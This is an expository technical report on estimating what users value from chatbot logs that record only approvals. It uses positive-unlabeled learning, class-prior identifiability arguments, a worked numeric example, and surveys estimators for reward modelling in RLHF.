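# Learning What Users Value When Only Approvals Are Recorded

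## What a record of approvals contains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as the right tone for a condolence letter. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to train another model, the *reward model*, to score outputs. Third, they have the language model, now called the *policy*, write responses, score those responses with the reward model, and adjust the policy to produce more of what scores well.

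Let x stand for an *output*: a prompt together with the response the model gave to it. If r(x) is the reward model's score, training the policy means maximising

average of r(x) − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy's responses have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the term's weight. Developers usually include the term because a reward model's scores are only estimates. They can be badly wrong for outputs unlike the ones in its training data, so a policy that drifts far enough can get high scores for responses no user would want.

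RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that relies on automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Reward models built from human judgments cover tasks that can't be checked this way, and for those tasks developers need evidence of what people want.

Developers usually pay for evidence of what users value. To train InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training became the standard method, OpenAI paid people to compare responses to about 33,000 prompts. A product with many users collects cheaper evidence when people tap a heart under a response or copy it into a document. Each recorded positive reaction like these is an *approval*. Many products log only approvals, so the rest of the record consists of *unlabeled outputs*, which have no recorded reaction.

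*Positive-unlabeled learning*, the branch of machine learning that deals with such records, trains a classifier from some examples known to be positive and others of unknown class. Bekker and Davis's survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2020), gives medical records as a typical case. A medical record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed and usually omits those the patient doesn't have. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, so its absence from a record is weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

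### Why silence is ambiguous

An output is *valued* if the user was satisfied with it, whether or not they said so. When an output has no reaction, the user either did not value it or valued it and moved on.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies a response only if they liked it and were going to act on a response they liked. Neither fact is observed directly. If either is false, the log records nothing, so someone who reads a useful answer and closes the tab looks the same as someone who gave up on a bad one.

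To put this in symbols, write y = 1 when the user values the output and s = 1 when the user approves it. Two probabilities then describe any output x:

- the *value probability* v(x) = P(y = 1 | x), the probability that the user values it;
- the *approval propensity* e(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x), the probability that the user approves it, given that the user values it.

The value probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the same answer may satisfy one person and annoy another. An approval can come from a user who valued the output or from one who did not, so

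P(s = 1 | x) = P(s = 1, y = 1 | x) + P(s = 1, y = 0 | x).

Positive-unlabeled learning assumes that the last term is zero: nobody approves an output they did not value. The remaining term splits by the ordinary rule for joint probabilities into P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x). Hence

P(approved | x) = e(x) · v(x).

With enough data, a developer can estimate the approval rate for any kind of output by counting. But the log doesn't show separately what share of users value the output and what share of those users approve it. An approval rate of 4.5% would result if 90% of users valued the output and 5% of those approved it, or if 45% valued it and 10% of those approved it.

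The assumption behind the equation is reasonable but doesn't always hold. People sometimes copy faulty code to complain about it to a colleague. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined praise in two public collections of chatbot conversations. In one of them, it found that many of the prompts behind the praise were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and that the praise served to encourage it. Some of that praise may be sincere. If so, the equation holds, but a satisfied user doesn't guarantee a good output. Where the praise is insincere, the term that the derivation set to zero is slightly above zero.

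### A running example

Suppose a product logs 100,000 outputs. Half are type A, correct and direct, with v = 0.9. The other half are type B, pleasant but thin, with v = 0.3. Users therefore value 45,000 of the A outputs and 15,000 of the B outputs. Suppose each valued output, of either type, has a 5% chance of receiving an approval. The expected counts are as follows.

| | Type A | Type B | All |
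|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Valued and approved | 2,250 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Valued, no reaction | 42,750 | 14,250 | 57,000 |
| Not valued, no reaction | 5,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 |
| Unlabeled in total | 47,750 | 49,250 | 97,000 |

The product's developers see the first, second and last rows of figures. They cannot see that users valued 57,000 of the 97,000 unlabeled outputs and did not value the other 40,000. A developer who marks every unlabeled output as a failure mislabels about 59% of them.

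When approvals are this rare, silence is also very weak evidence about any one output. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a user valued an output despite giving no reaction is

v(x) · (1 − e(x)) / (1 − e(x) · v(x)).

For type A this comes to 0.895, compared with 0.9 before looking at the log. For type B it is 0.289, compared with 0.3. Learning that an output drew no reaction should therefore hardly change a developer's opinion of it. Across many outputs, however, the log does show a difference in approval rates, with 4.5% for type A and 1.5% for type B.

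Two averages summarise the log. The *class prior* π is the share of all outputs that users value, here 60,000 out of 100,000, or 0.6. The *label frequency* c is the share of valued outputs that receive an approval, here 3,000 out of 60,000, or 0.05. Their product is the approval rate, 3%, which a developer can calculate from the log, so a developer who knows either π or c can work out the other.

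In the example, the 5% applies to both types. This is the *constant-propensity assumption*, that every valued output is equally likely to draw an approval, so e(x) = c for all x. The technical literature calls it "selected completely at random", or SCAR. It makes the approved outputs a fair sample of the valued ones, so Type A supplies 75% of both in the table. Real products may well violate the assumption, since people copy factual answers more readily than small talk, even when they enjoyed the small talk.

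Even with constant propensity, the class prior π is hard to estimate. Bekker and Davis explain that without further assumptions it is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind recorded would not determine it. Few approvals could mean that users value little, or that they value a lot but seldom record approval.

The weakest extra condition in their survey is *irreducibility*, which requires that the distribution of outputs users do not value is not a mixture containing the distribution of valued ones. In practice, there must be some kind of output that users almost always value. The running example does not meet this condition, because even type A fails one user in ten.

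A developer who cannot determine the class prior π may have to assume a value for it. The *prior ratio* k is the value assumed in training divided by the true value. For example, if the developer assumes 0.3 and the true value is 0.6, then k = 0.5.

### One log or two samples

Developers can obtain approvals and unlabeled outputs in two ways, and the difference affects the arithmetic. In the running example, both come from a single log. Users approved 3,000 of the 100,000 outputs, and the remaining 97,000 form the unlabeled set. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *one-sample* setting. In the *two-sample* setting, the developer collects a set of approvals and independently samples outputs from all traffic, regardless of how users reacted to them.

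The share of valued outputs in a two-sample unlabeled set is simply π. In a one-sample log it is lower, because the approvals have taken some of the valued outputs away. The share among the leftovers is

(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ),

which in the running example is 0.57 / 0.97, or about 0.588 instead of 0.6. A gap that small will rarely matter next to the other uncertainties. It grows with the label frequency, though. If users approved half of everything they valued, the leftover share would drop to 0.43.

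Several well-known training methods are designed for two-sample data. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that the accuracy of these methods falls significantly when researchers apply them to one-sample data without a correction, and that published comparisons had mostly overlooked the mismatch. For a product log, one easy remedy is to put the approvals back and treat all 100,000 outputs as the unlabeled set, which restores the share to 0.6.

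When positive and unlabeled examples are collected as two separate samples, they may come from different populations. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025), a theoretical study of how much data such learning needs, describes an app whose positive examples are its existing users and whose unlabeled examples are random people from a wider pool. A chatbot developer who paired last year's hearts with this month's traffic would have a similar problem. The older approvals reflect what an earlier model wrote for an earlier set of users, and no formula for π corrects for that difference.

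### How rare approvals are

Users rarely send chatbots explicit praise. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT models. They had a language model classify each user's next message as positive, negative or neutral about the response before it. About 82% of the messages carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative, for instance because the user pointed out an error, and 1% were positive.

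They then checked 200 of these classifications by hand. About 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous response. The other 14% were follow-up questions on the same subject, which might equally signal interest or an incomplete answer.

The 1% is the share of all responses that drew typed praise, so it does not count hearts or copies. It also differs from the label frequency, which is the share of valued responses that drew praise and would be about 1.7% if users had valued 60% of the responses.

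Users rarely press feedback buttons either. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant. Of roughly 36,000 turns, about 200, or 0.6%, received a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The study attributes this to a "fundamental lack of user motivation to interrupt their work". *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports "Love" reactions on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. The 3% in the running example is high by comparison.

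Both studies of typed messages also found far more complaint than praise. Among the Google developers, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because dissatisfied users have to say what was wrong to get a better answer, while satisfied users can carry on. A log that holds only approvals therefore omits the kind of reaction users express most often.

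### Comparisons and thumbs-down

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The standard way to use such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability of the choice at

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A reward model trained this way can say which of two answers people prefer, but it has no fixed point that separates a satisfactory answer from an unsatisfactory one.

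An approval log has no rejected responses. The user normally saw one response and either reacted or did not. A developer could create pairs by matching each approved output with a random unlabeled one and treating the unlabeled one as rejected. In the running example, 59% of the outputs treated as rejected would be ones that users had valued. The two outputs in a pair would also usually answer different prompts, so an answer to an easy question could beat an answer to a hard one regardless of their quality.

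Logs that also hold thumbs-down are much easier to work with. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, assume both kinds of button. They train a classifier to tell thumbs-up outputs from thumbs-down ones and use its raw score as the reward. In simplified form, the quantity they minimise is

−(average of log σ(r(x) − δ) over thumbs-up) − (average of log σ(δ − r(x)) over thumbs-down),

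with δ a shift halfway between the average scores of the two groups. They prove that the unshifted version is an upper bound on the loss of a leading pairwise method, Direct Preference Optimization, which helps explain why single ratings can stand in for comparisons. On a dataset of paired preferences their method did about as well as the pairwise one.

An approval log contains no thumbs-down, so it provides no data for the second half of that loss. A model can then drive the first half towards zero by giving every output an enormous score. Something has to pull scores down, and only the unlabeled set is left to do this, though users valued most of it in the running example.

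Even logs that record both approvals and disapprovals have gaps. According to the 2024 preprint of the same work, a model that writes well and codes badly will collect thumbs-up on writing prompts and thumbs-down on coding prompts, so its method reweights the data to compensate. In the test of that correction, a helpfulness score of 5 counted as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down. Every response therefore had a rating, whereas the Google developers left more than 99% of turns unrated.

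### Ranking, probabilities and the overall share

How much the missing information matters depends on what a developer wants from the log. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta improves its social chatbots. In one step, a reward model scores several responses to a prompt, and the developers keep the best one for further training only if its score clears a fixed threshold. Picking the best response requires only a correct *ranking*. Applying a threshold that means "at least 70% of users would value this" requires a *calibrated value probability*, one that matches the true v(x). Someone who reports to management on how satisfied users are needs only the overall *share valued*, π.

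The ranking is the easiest of these to obtain. If propensity is constant, P(approved | x) equals c · v(x), and multiplying by a constant does not change the order. A developer can mark all unlabeled outputs as negative, train an ordinary classifier to predict approvals, and get 0.045 for type A and 0.015 for type B. Both numbers are far too low as estimates of value, but they correctly rank A above B, and the developer does not need to know c. The ranking is also preserved under a weaker condition that Bekker and Davis describe, in which users are more likely to approve the kinds of output they are more likely to value. The ranking can be wrong if users give hearts for pleasantness but not for correctness.

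Calibrated probabilities require both constant propensity and a value for c. Dividing the two predictions by the correct c, 0.05, gives the true values, 0.9 and 0.3. A developer who wrongly believed that c was 0.10 would get 0.45 and 0.15, which are in the right order but half the true values. Type A would then fall below the 70% threshold, although 90% of users value it.

Estimating the overall share requires less than calibration in one respect, because a developer can measure the share without using the approvals. Asking users about a random sample of outputs gives an estimate of π that depends on no assumption about who taps the heart, provided that enough users answer honestly. If the survey estimated π at 60%, the label frequency would be 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05. Turning that into a value probability for each output would still require the constant-propensity assumption, because the survey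 gives only the average propensity, and one type's propensity might be above that average and the other's below it.

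## Whether the data can reveal the share of outputs users value

Without a survey, a developer has only the log. In the running example, the 3,000 approvals determine that the product cπ is 0.03, but not the values of c and π separately. Users may have valued 60% of outputs and approved 5% of those, as they did in the example, or valued 30% and approved 10% of those.

Splitting the approvals by type doesn't reveal the share of outputs users value. The log has 2,250 approvals for type A and 750 for type B, but halving both value probabilities and doubling the label frequency would leave both counts unchanged.

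| | Users value 60% | Users value 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Value probability, type A | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Value probability, type B | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Label frequency c | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Valued outputs | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Approvals, type A | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Approvals, type B | 750 | 750 |

A longer log would not help, because the expected counts in the two columns would still match.

### The mixture argument

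Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) set out the general argument in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, which is about finding abnormal cases in unsorted data when the only labeled examples are normal. In this report, the valued outputs correspond to the normal cases.

Let F be the distribution of all outputs, meaning the proportion that each kind of output makes up. Let H be the distribution of valued outputs and G the distribution of those users did not value. Then

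F = πH + (1 − π)G.

Under the constant-propensity assumption, the approvals are a fair sample from H. A developer with unlimited data would therefore know F and H exactly, but would have no sample from G.

Now pick any amount δ between 0 and π, and move that much of H into the group of outputs that users did not value:

F = (π − δ)H + (1 − π + δ)G′, where G′ = [(1 − π)G + δH] / (1 − π + δ).

Multiplying out the second term gives (1 − π)G + δH, and this δH replaces the δH removed from the first term. G′ is a valid distribution because it is a weighted average of G and H. F and H are unchanged, but the share of valued outputs is now π − δ.

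In the running example, F is half type A and half type B, H is 75% type A, and G is 12.5% type A. If δ = 0.3, G′ is about 39% type A. In that case, shown in the right-hand column of the table, users did not value 70,000 outputs, of which 27,500 were type A. The developer cannot rule this out, because the log does not identify any output that users did not value.

### The range that fits a log

A developer can also do the reverse and move outputs from G to H's side, but only while what remains of G is still a distribution, with no negative proportions. This limits how large π can be.

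The limit is easiest to derive from approval rates. Under constant propensity, the approval rate for output x is c · v(x). Suppose the developer guesses that the label frequency is c′. The guess implies a value probability for each kind of output, namely its approval rate divided by c′, and it implies an overall share π′ equal to the overall approval rate divided by c′. Two things can rule a guess out. Since no value probability can exceed 1, c′ must be at least as large as the highest approval rate of any kind of output. And c′ is itself a probability, so it cannot exceed 1 either. Hence

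overall approval rate ≤ π′ ≤ overall approval rate / highest approval rate.

The overall approval rate is cπ, and the highest approval rate for any kind of output is c · max v, where max v is the highest probability that users value an output of a given kind. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels c, so the upper end of the range is π / max v.

In the running example, the share of outputs users value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.03 / 0.045, or about 0.667. At the lower end, users value only 3,000 outputs and approve all of them. At the upper end, they value every type A output and a third of type B, and approve 4.5% of what they value. The true share is 0.6, but the log gives no reason to prefer it to any other value in the range.

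Jain, White and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, proved the corresponding result for two-sample data. Every share above zero fits the data, up to the smallest ratio of F to H over all kinds of output, and no higher share does. For type A that ratio is 0.5 / 0.75, which again gives 0.667. The lower end drops to zero because the number of approvals in a two-sample dataset reflects how many the developer chose to collect. They also note that when someone fits such a model by maximum likelihood, the likelihood should be flat across the range and fall only beyond its upper end. Collecting more data locates the upper end more precisely but doesn't single out a value below it.

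The upper end is still useful. In the example, it would refute a claim that users are satisfied with 80% of outputs. The lower end is so low that it refutes almost nothing, but outside knowledge can raise it. If a developer is confident that users approve at most a fifth of the outputs they value, the developer can put the share at 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15 or more.

Ranking outputs doesn't require knowing π, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that filtering them doesn't either. Suppose a developer wants to discard as many unsatisfactory outputs as possible while discarding at most 5% of the valued ones. The best filter is the one that discards as much general traffic as possible while discarding at most 5% of approved outputs, whatever the value of π.

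### Assumptions that pick one value

A developer can get a single number only by assuming something about the outputs users do not value. Bekker and Davis list the usual assumptions from strongest to weakest. All of them imply that max v is 1, so the upper end of the range, π / max v, equals π.

The strongest assumption, *separable classes*, is that everyone values a given output or nobody does. Every kind of output would then have an approval rate of either c or zero. The running example's rates of 4.5% and 1.5% contradict this unless type B mixes outputs everyone values with outputs nobody values, and a finer description could tell them apart. The assumption is hard to believe for language models anyway, since people differ over how long, cautious and friendly an answer should be.

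An *anchor set* is a much weaker requirement, because it needs only one kind of output that users always value. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) defines it as a set that contains at least some fixed share of the valued outputs and none of the others. The approval rate inside the set then equals c. Suppose the example product also handled unit conversions, users valued every one, and conversions made up 1% of valued outputs. The log would contain about 600 conversions with about 30 approvals, so c would be 30 / 600 = 0.05, and π would be 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6.

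Ramaswamy and colleagues also propose a more flexible version, which replaces the set with a scoring function. In its strict form, the function assigns its lowest score to every output that users did not value and a higher average score to the outputs they did, so any output that scores above the minimum must be valued. They call this condition "separability", which can be confused with separable classes, and Bekker and Davis recommend the name "positive function" instead.

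The weakest assumption on the list is irreducibility, which means that G cannot be written as γH + (1 − γ)Q for any γ above zero and any distribution Q. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is equivalent to requiring max v to be 1. Unlike an anchor set, irreducibility doesn't require any kind of output to reach 1, only that some kinds, however rare, come arbitrarily close.

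In the running example, irreducibility fails, so a method that assumes it reports 66,667 valued outputs instead of 60,000. Of the 40,000 outputs that users did not value, 5,000 are type A and 35,000 are type B. The 5,000 type A outputs and 1,667 of the type B outputs together have the same 75:25 split as the valued outputs. This group of 6,667 therefore looks like valued outputs, and the method counts it as valued.

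Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, give the error as (1 − π) times the largest share of G that could be distributed as H. In the example, that is 0.4 × 1/6, or 0.067. Equivalently, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 / max v, here 1 / 0.9, or 1.11. This factor is also the prior ratio k of a developer who trains with the estimate.

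### Whether any output is surely valued

Researchers disagree about how often it is reasonable to assume that some examples are certain to be positive. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, make this assumption and consider it approximately true in most practical cases. Zhu and colleagues give counterexamples, including one from marketing, in which a company uses data on past buyers to estimate what share of a population will buy its product. Even a detailed demographic profile can't make a purchase certain. Satisfaction with a chatbot's answer seems closer to this case, because it depends on what the user already knew, what they needed the answer for and how patient they were. A prompt and response reveal only part of that.

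In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each turn of a set of conversations with language models. All five agreed on about 25% of the turns. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels came from hired judges rather than the users themselves, and some of the unanimous ones may have been unfavourable.

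Even if five people all approve of an output, that is weak evidence that everyone values it. If 90% of people value an output, five randomly chosen judges will all approve of it 59% of the time. To be 95% confident that more than 99% of users value some kind of output, a developer would have to survey about 300 of them and find that every one approved.

People agree more when there is a fact to check. For *MEDAL* (2025), annotators looked for specific faults in chatbot conversations in several languages. They agreed on whether replies were non-factual or unsafe in over 95% of cases, but on whether replies were repetitive in only about three-quarters. In interviews afterwards, several annotators attributed the disagreements to personal opinion. Anchor sets are therefore most plausible for requests with one right answer, such as unit conversions. But a factually correct answer can still leave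 the user dissatisfied, perhaps because it puts the number after three paragraphs of explanation.

Another drawback of using factual answers as an anchor set is that people seem to copy them more readily than small talk, so their approval rate could be well above the average propensity. If that rate were 10% instead of 5%, the estimate of π would be 0.3. Hearts may have the opposite bias. Han and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on "Love" reactions mainly captures positive tone, so the outputs with the highest approval rate may simply be the warmest.

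If constant propensity holds, a small failure of irreducibility causes only a small error. If the best kind of output satisfies 97% of users, the estimate of π is 3% too high in relative terms. If it satisfies only 80%, the estimate is 25% too high. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for their training method. Suppose some kind of output has a value probability of at least 1 − ε. When the method's classifier sorts outputs by whether most users would value them, its error rate then exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most ε.

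A stricter threshold leaves less room for error. If max v is 0.9, an output that 65% of users value gets a value probability of 0.72, so it would wrongly pass a test meant to admit only outputs that at least 70% of users value.

More detailed records can bring max v closer to 1. Suppose half of the type A outputs went to users who had asked for something brief and valued every answer, while users valued 80% of the other half. Type A as a whole still has a value probability of 0.9. But once the log separates the two groups, their approval rates are 5% and 4%, and the upper end of the range falls to 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6, which is the true share.

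A developer cannot tell from the log whether this has happened. Yao and colleagues point out that testing irreducibility would require a sample of outputs that users did not value, and that sample is missing. A developer can avoid relying on irreducibility in two ways.

One way to determine π, as Zhu and colleagues show, is to find out the value probability for a single kind of output. If a survey found that users value 90% of type A outputs, π would be 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.6. Even an upper limit would help, since knowing that users value at most 95% of type A outputs would lower the top of the range from 0.667 to 0.633. Unlike a survey of all outputs, this method depends on constant propensity.

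The other is to replace irreducibility with an assumption that can be tested. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) assumes that two features are statistically independent within a class. In an approval log, that class is the outputs users did not value. The developer tries a share π′, subtracts π′H from F and rescales the remainder to get a candidate for G. If π′ is too low, some valued outputs remain in the candidate. If valued outputs tend to be both short and specific, for instance, those two features will be associated in the candidate. The association disappears at the correct π′.

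The equation for π′ can have two solutions, in which case the developer needs another set of features to choose between them. Hirose and colleagues also show how to test the independence assumption statistically without labeled negatives. But chatbot logs may not contain suitable features. Length and topic, for example, may both be related to satisfaction, but they are also related to each other, since answers about code tend to be long.

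### Why irreducibility allows slow convergence

If irreducibility does hold, unlimited data would determine π, but no finite amount is guaranteed to give an estimate close to it.

Two hypothetical products illustrate why. In the first, users value all type A outputs and a third of type B, and they approve 4.5% of what they value, so π is 0.667. The second is the running example, where π is 0.6, plus a type C that makes up one output in a million and that users always value. Irreducibility holds for both products. Their logs differ only in type C, whose approval rate in the second product is 5%, slightly above type A's 4.5%.

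A log of 100,000 outputs has only about a 10% chance of containing even one type C output. To distinguish an approval rate of 5% from 4.5% with reasonable confidence, a developer would need roughly 7,600 type C outputs, which means logging 7.6 billion outputs in total. Even with a log that long, the same difficulty would arise if type C outputs were a thousand times rarer.

Blanchard and colleagues prove this in general. They construct an estimator that converges to the right answer whenever irreducibility holds. But they also prove that for any estimator and any fixed amount of data, some distributions produce an average error above a constant that does not shrink as the amount of data grows. The two results are compatible because the error for any one product approaches zero as the data grows, but no sample size is large enough for every product.

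Translated to approvals, their method gives an upper confidence limit on the share of valued outputs that is valid for any distributions. They find that two-sample data allow no comparable lower limit, apart from the trivial one of zero, because there could always be a rare kind of output that would reveal a much lower share. A lower limit is possible if the list of possible kinds is fixed and finite, because once each kind has collected plenty of approvals, no unseen rare kind could lower the estimate much. But a short list means broad categories, and averaging over a broad category tends to pull max v below 1.

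Dividing the log more finely can also mislead a developer, because small groups can have high approval rates by chance. Suppose a developer split the 50,000 type A outputs into 2,500 groups of 20. By chance alone, about 28 groups would have four or more approvals, an approval rate of at least 20%. If the developer took 20% as the highest approval rate, they would conclude that users value at most 15% of outputs.

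An anchor set prevents slow convergence because its members make up a fixed share of the valued outputs and so keep appearing as the log grows. Scott (2015) established a rate under an added assumption of this kind in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*. According to Yao and colleagues, the error shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller sample, so quadrupling the data roughly halves the error.

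A smaller anchor set still makes the estimate less precise. With the 30 approved unit conversions, the estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.11 from chance alone. If the set held 10% of the valued outputs instead of 1%, there would be 300 approvals and the standard error would be about 0.035.

In practice, a developer might train a classifier to tell approved outputs from unlabeled ones and use the highest-scoring outputs as the anchor set. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the trade-off in choosing the set's size. A small set gives a noisy estimate because it contains few approvals. A larger set reduces the noise but may include outputs that users did not value, which pushes the estimate up. If the set were all of type A, the estimate would again be 0.667.

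### Accidental approvals

So far we have assumed that every approval comes from a user who valued the output. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, drop that assumption, noting that some people on social networks "like" posts they don't like. Let ρ be the share of approvals that are genuine. The approved outputs then follow the distribution ρH + (1 − ρ)G, and the developer has to estimate ρ as well as the share of outputs users value.

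Accidental approvals make the approved outputs look more like ordinary traffic, which raises the upper end of the range. If some outputs are always valued, ignoring the accidents inflates the estimate by a factor of 1 / ρ, so the estimate is about 5% too high if 5% of approvals are accidental. In the running example, suppose 150 of the 3,000 approvals were accidental and fell on type A and type B in the same proportions as the outputs users did not value. The log would then contain about 2,156 approvals for type A and 844 for type B, and the upper end of the range would rise from 0.667 to 0.696. The lower end would fall because an approval would no longer prove that anyone valued the output.

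Correcting for accidents requires a stronger assumption, *mutual irreducibility*. Besides outputs that users almost always value, there must be others that they almost never value. Jain, White and Radivojac prove that this assumption determines both π and ρ, and that the solution makes the two groups as different as the data permit.

When the assumption is false, the correction can cause a larger error than the accidents do. In the running example, the two most different groups possible are one entirely of type A and one entirely of type B. The method would estimate that users value exactly half of the outputs, and it would count all 844 approvals of type B as accidents. That estimate is slightly further from the true 0.6 than the 0.696 a developer would get by ignoring the accidents, and the estimated accident rate would be 28% instead of 5%.

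## Estimating the share of valued outputs

Most methods of positive-unlabeled learning take the class prior π as an input. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) still assumes that the developer knows π, and refers anyone who doesn't to estimators from 2015, 2016 and 2021. A developer can calculate π from the log or ask users about a sample of outputs. The calculations rely on constant propensity. In the running example, they don't recover the true share of 0.6 even with unlimited data, unless the developer adds information from outside the log.

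### Averages and maximums

Elkan and Noto proposed the best-known calculation in 2008. The developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict approvals, treating every unlabeled output as a negative. The developer then averages its predictions over a held-out set of approved outputs and takes that average as the label frequency c. In the running example, the classifier predicts 0.045 for type A and 0.015 for type B, and 75% of the approved outputs are type A. The average is

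0.75 × 0.045 + 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.0375,

which gives π = 0.03 / 0.0375 = 0.8.

This estimate is too high because each prediction equals c · v(x), so the average prediction equals c times the average value probability of the approved outputs. That average is 0.75 here. It would be 1 only if users were certain to value every kind of output that draws an approval, which is the assumption of separable classes. A c of 0.0375 is also inconsistent with the log, because the value probability of type A would then be 0.045 / 0.0375, or 1.2, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

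Taking the highest prediction instead of the average gives c = 0.045 and π = 0.667. This version needs only one kind of output that users always value. Its estimates are still wrong because the best kind in the example, type A, satisfies only 90% of users.

The maximum is also sensitive to mistakes, since a single wrong prediction of 0.09 would halve the estimate to 0.333. Bekker and Davis describe a related method, TIcE, that is more robust. It uses a decision tree to search for the group of outputs with the highest approval rate. Because it uses counts over whole groups, one bad prediction matters less. In the running example, it would find type A and also return 0.667.

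### Matching distributions

Another approach compares the distribution of approved outputs, H, with that of all outputs, F. du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016), in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, analyse *partial matching*, which multiplies H by a number θ and picks the θ that brings θH closest to F. One common measure of closeness is the Pearson divergence, which squares the relative gaps. Type A's share of H is 1.5 times its share of F, and type B's is half, so the quantity to minimise is

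½ × [0.5 × (1.5θ − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.5θ − 1)²].

The minimum is at θ = 0.8, the same answer that Elkan and Noto's method gives. Their method is a case of partial matching. The model θH has no component for outputs that users did not value, so θ increases to account for some of them too. du Plessis and colleagues prove that partial matching with the Pearson divergence, or others like it, overestimates π whenever the two classes overlap.

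They address this by imposing an infinite penalty on any θ that makes θH larger than F anywhere. For example, at θ = 0.8, valued type A outputs would make up 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the log, but only 50% of the log is type A. The largest θ that avoids this contradiction is 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.667. They recommend combining the penalty with the L1 distance, the sum of absolute gaps, because the distance for each candidate θ then has a formula that is quick to compute.

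In their 2016 tests on images of handwritten digits, the penalised method was accurate overall, while Elkan and Noto's method and unpenalised Pearson matching did worse when the class prior was small. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) builds on the same penalty and credits it with removing the systematic overestimation. The penalty does this only if there is some kind of output that users always value. In the running example, it lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.667, but the true share is 0.6.

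The kernel method that Ramaswamy and colleagues published in 2016 subtracts π′H from F for each candidate share π′ and rescales the remainder, which gives the distribution that the outputs users did not value would have at that share. The method estimates the point at which this stops being a possible distribution. The remainder is possible up to π′ = 0.667, but at 0.7 type A would have to make up −8% of it.

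Real outputs don't come sorted into two types, so the method uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. The method represents each distribution by its average similarities and computes the distance from the remainder to the nearest valid distribution. With unlimited data, this distance would stay at zero and then start to rise. With limited data, the start of the rise is hard to locate, so the method picks the point where the slope passes a threshold. The KM2 variant sets the threshold a fifth of the way from the slope at the start to the slope at the end.

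The method needs no classifier, and under the "separability" condition its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But its published algorithm searches only up to a share of 0.9, so it would underestimate satisfaction with a product whose users value 95% of outputs. It is also slow. In Bekker and Davis's comparison on 11 datasets, KM2 and TIcE were the most accurate methods, but KM2 could run only on small subsets of the data.

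These methods require an unlabeled sample that represents all traffic, so a developer with a single log should add the approved outputs back to the unlabeled ones before estimating the share. Using only the 97,000 outputs without a reaction, the methods would estimate the share at 0.656.

### Estimating and training in turns

A classifier trained with a good estimate of π can help to improve that estimate. In *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior*, Kato, Xu and colleagues (2018) assume a share, train a classifier of value under that assumption, and average its predictions over the unlabeled data. They then repeat these steps with the average as the new assumed share.

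If the developer in the running example starts with an estimate of 0.9, the classifier predicts 1, the maximum, for type A and 0.45 for type B, which average 0.725. The next rounds give 0.681 and 0.670, and the estimate settles at 0.667. Starting at 0.5 instead gives predictions of 0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.5, so the estimate never changes. The loop cannot distinguish among the shares that fit the log, so it returns either the largest of them or the developer's starting estimate.

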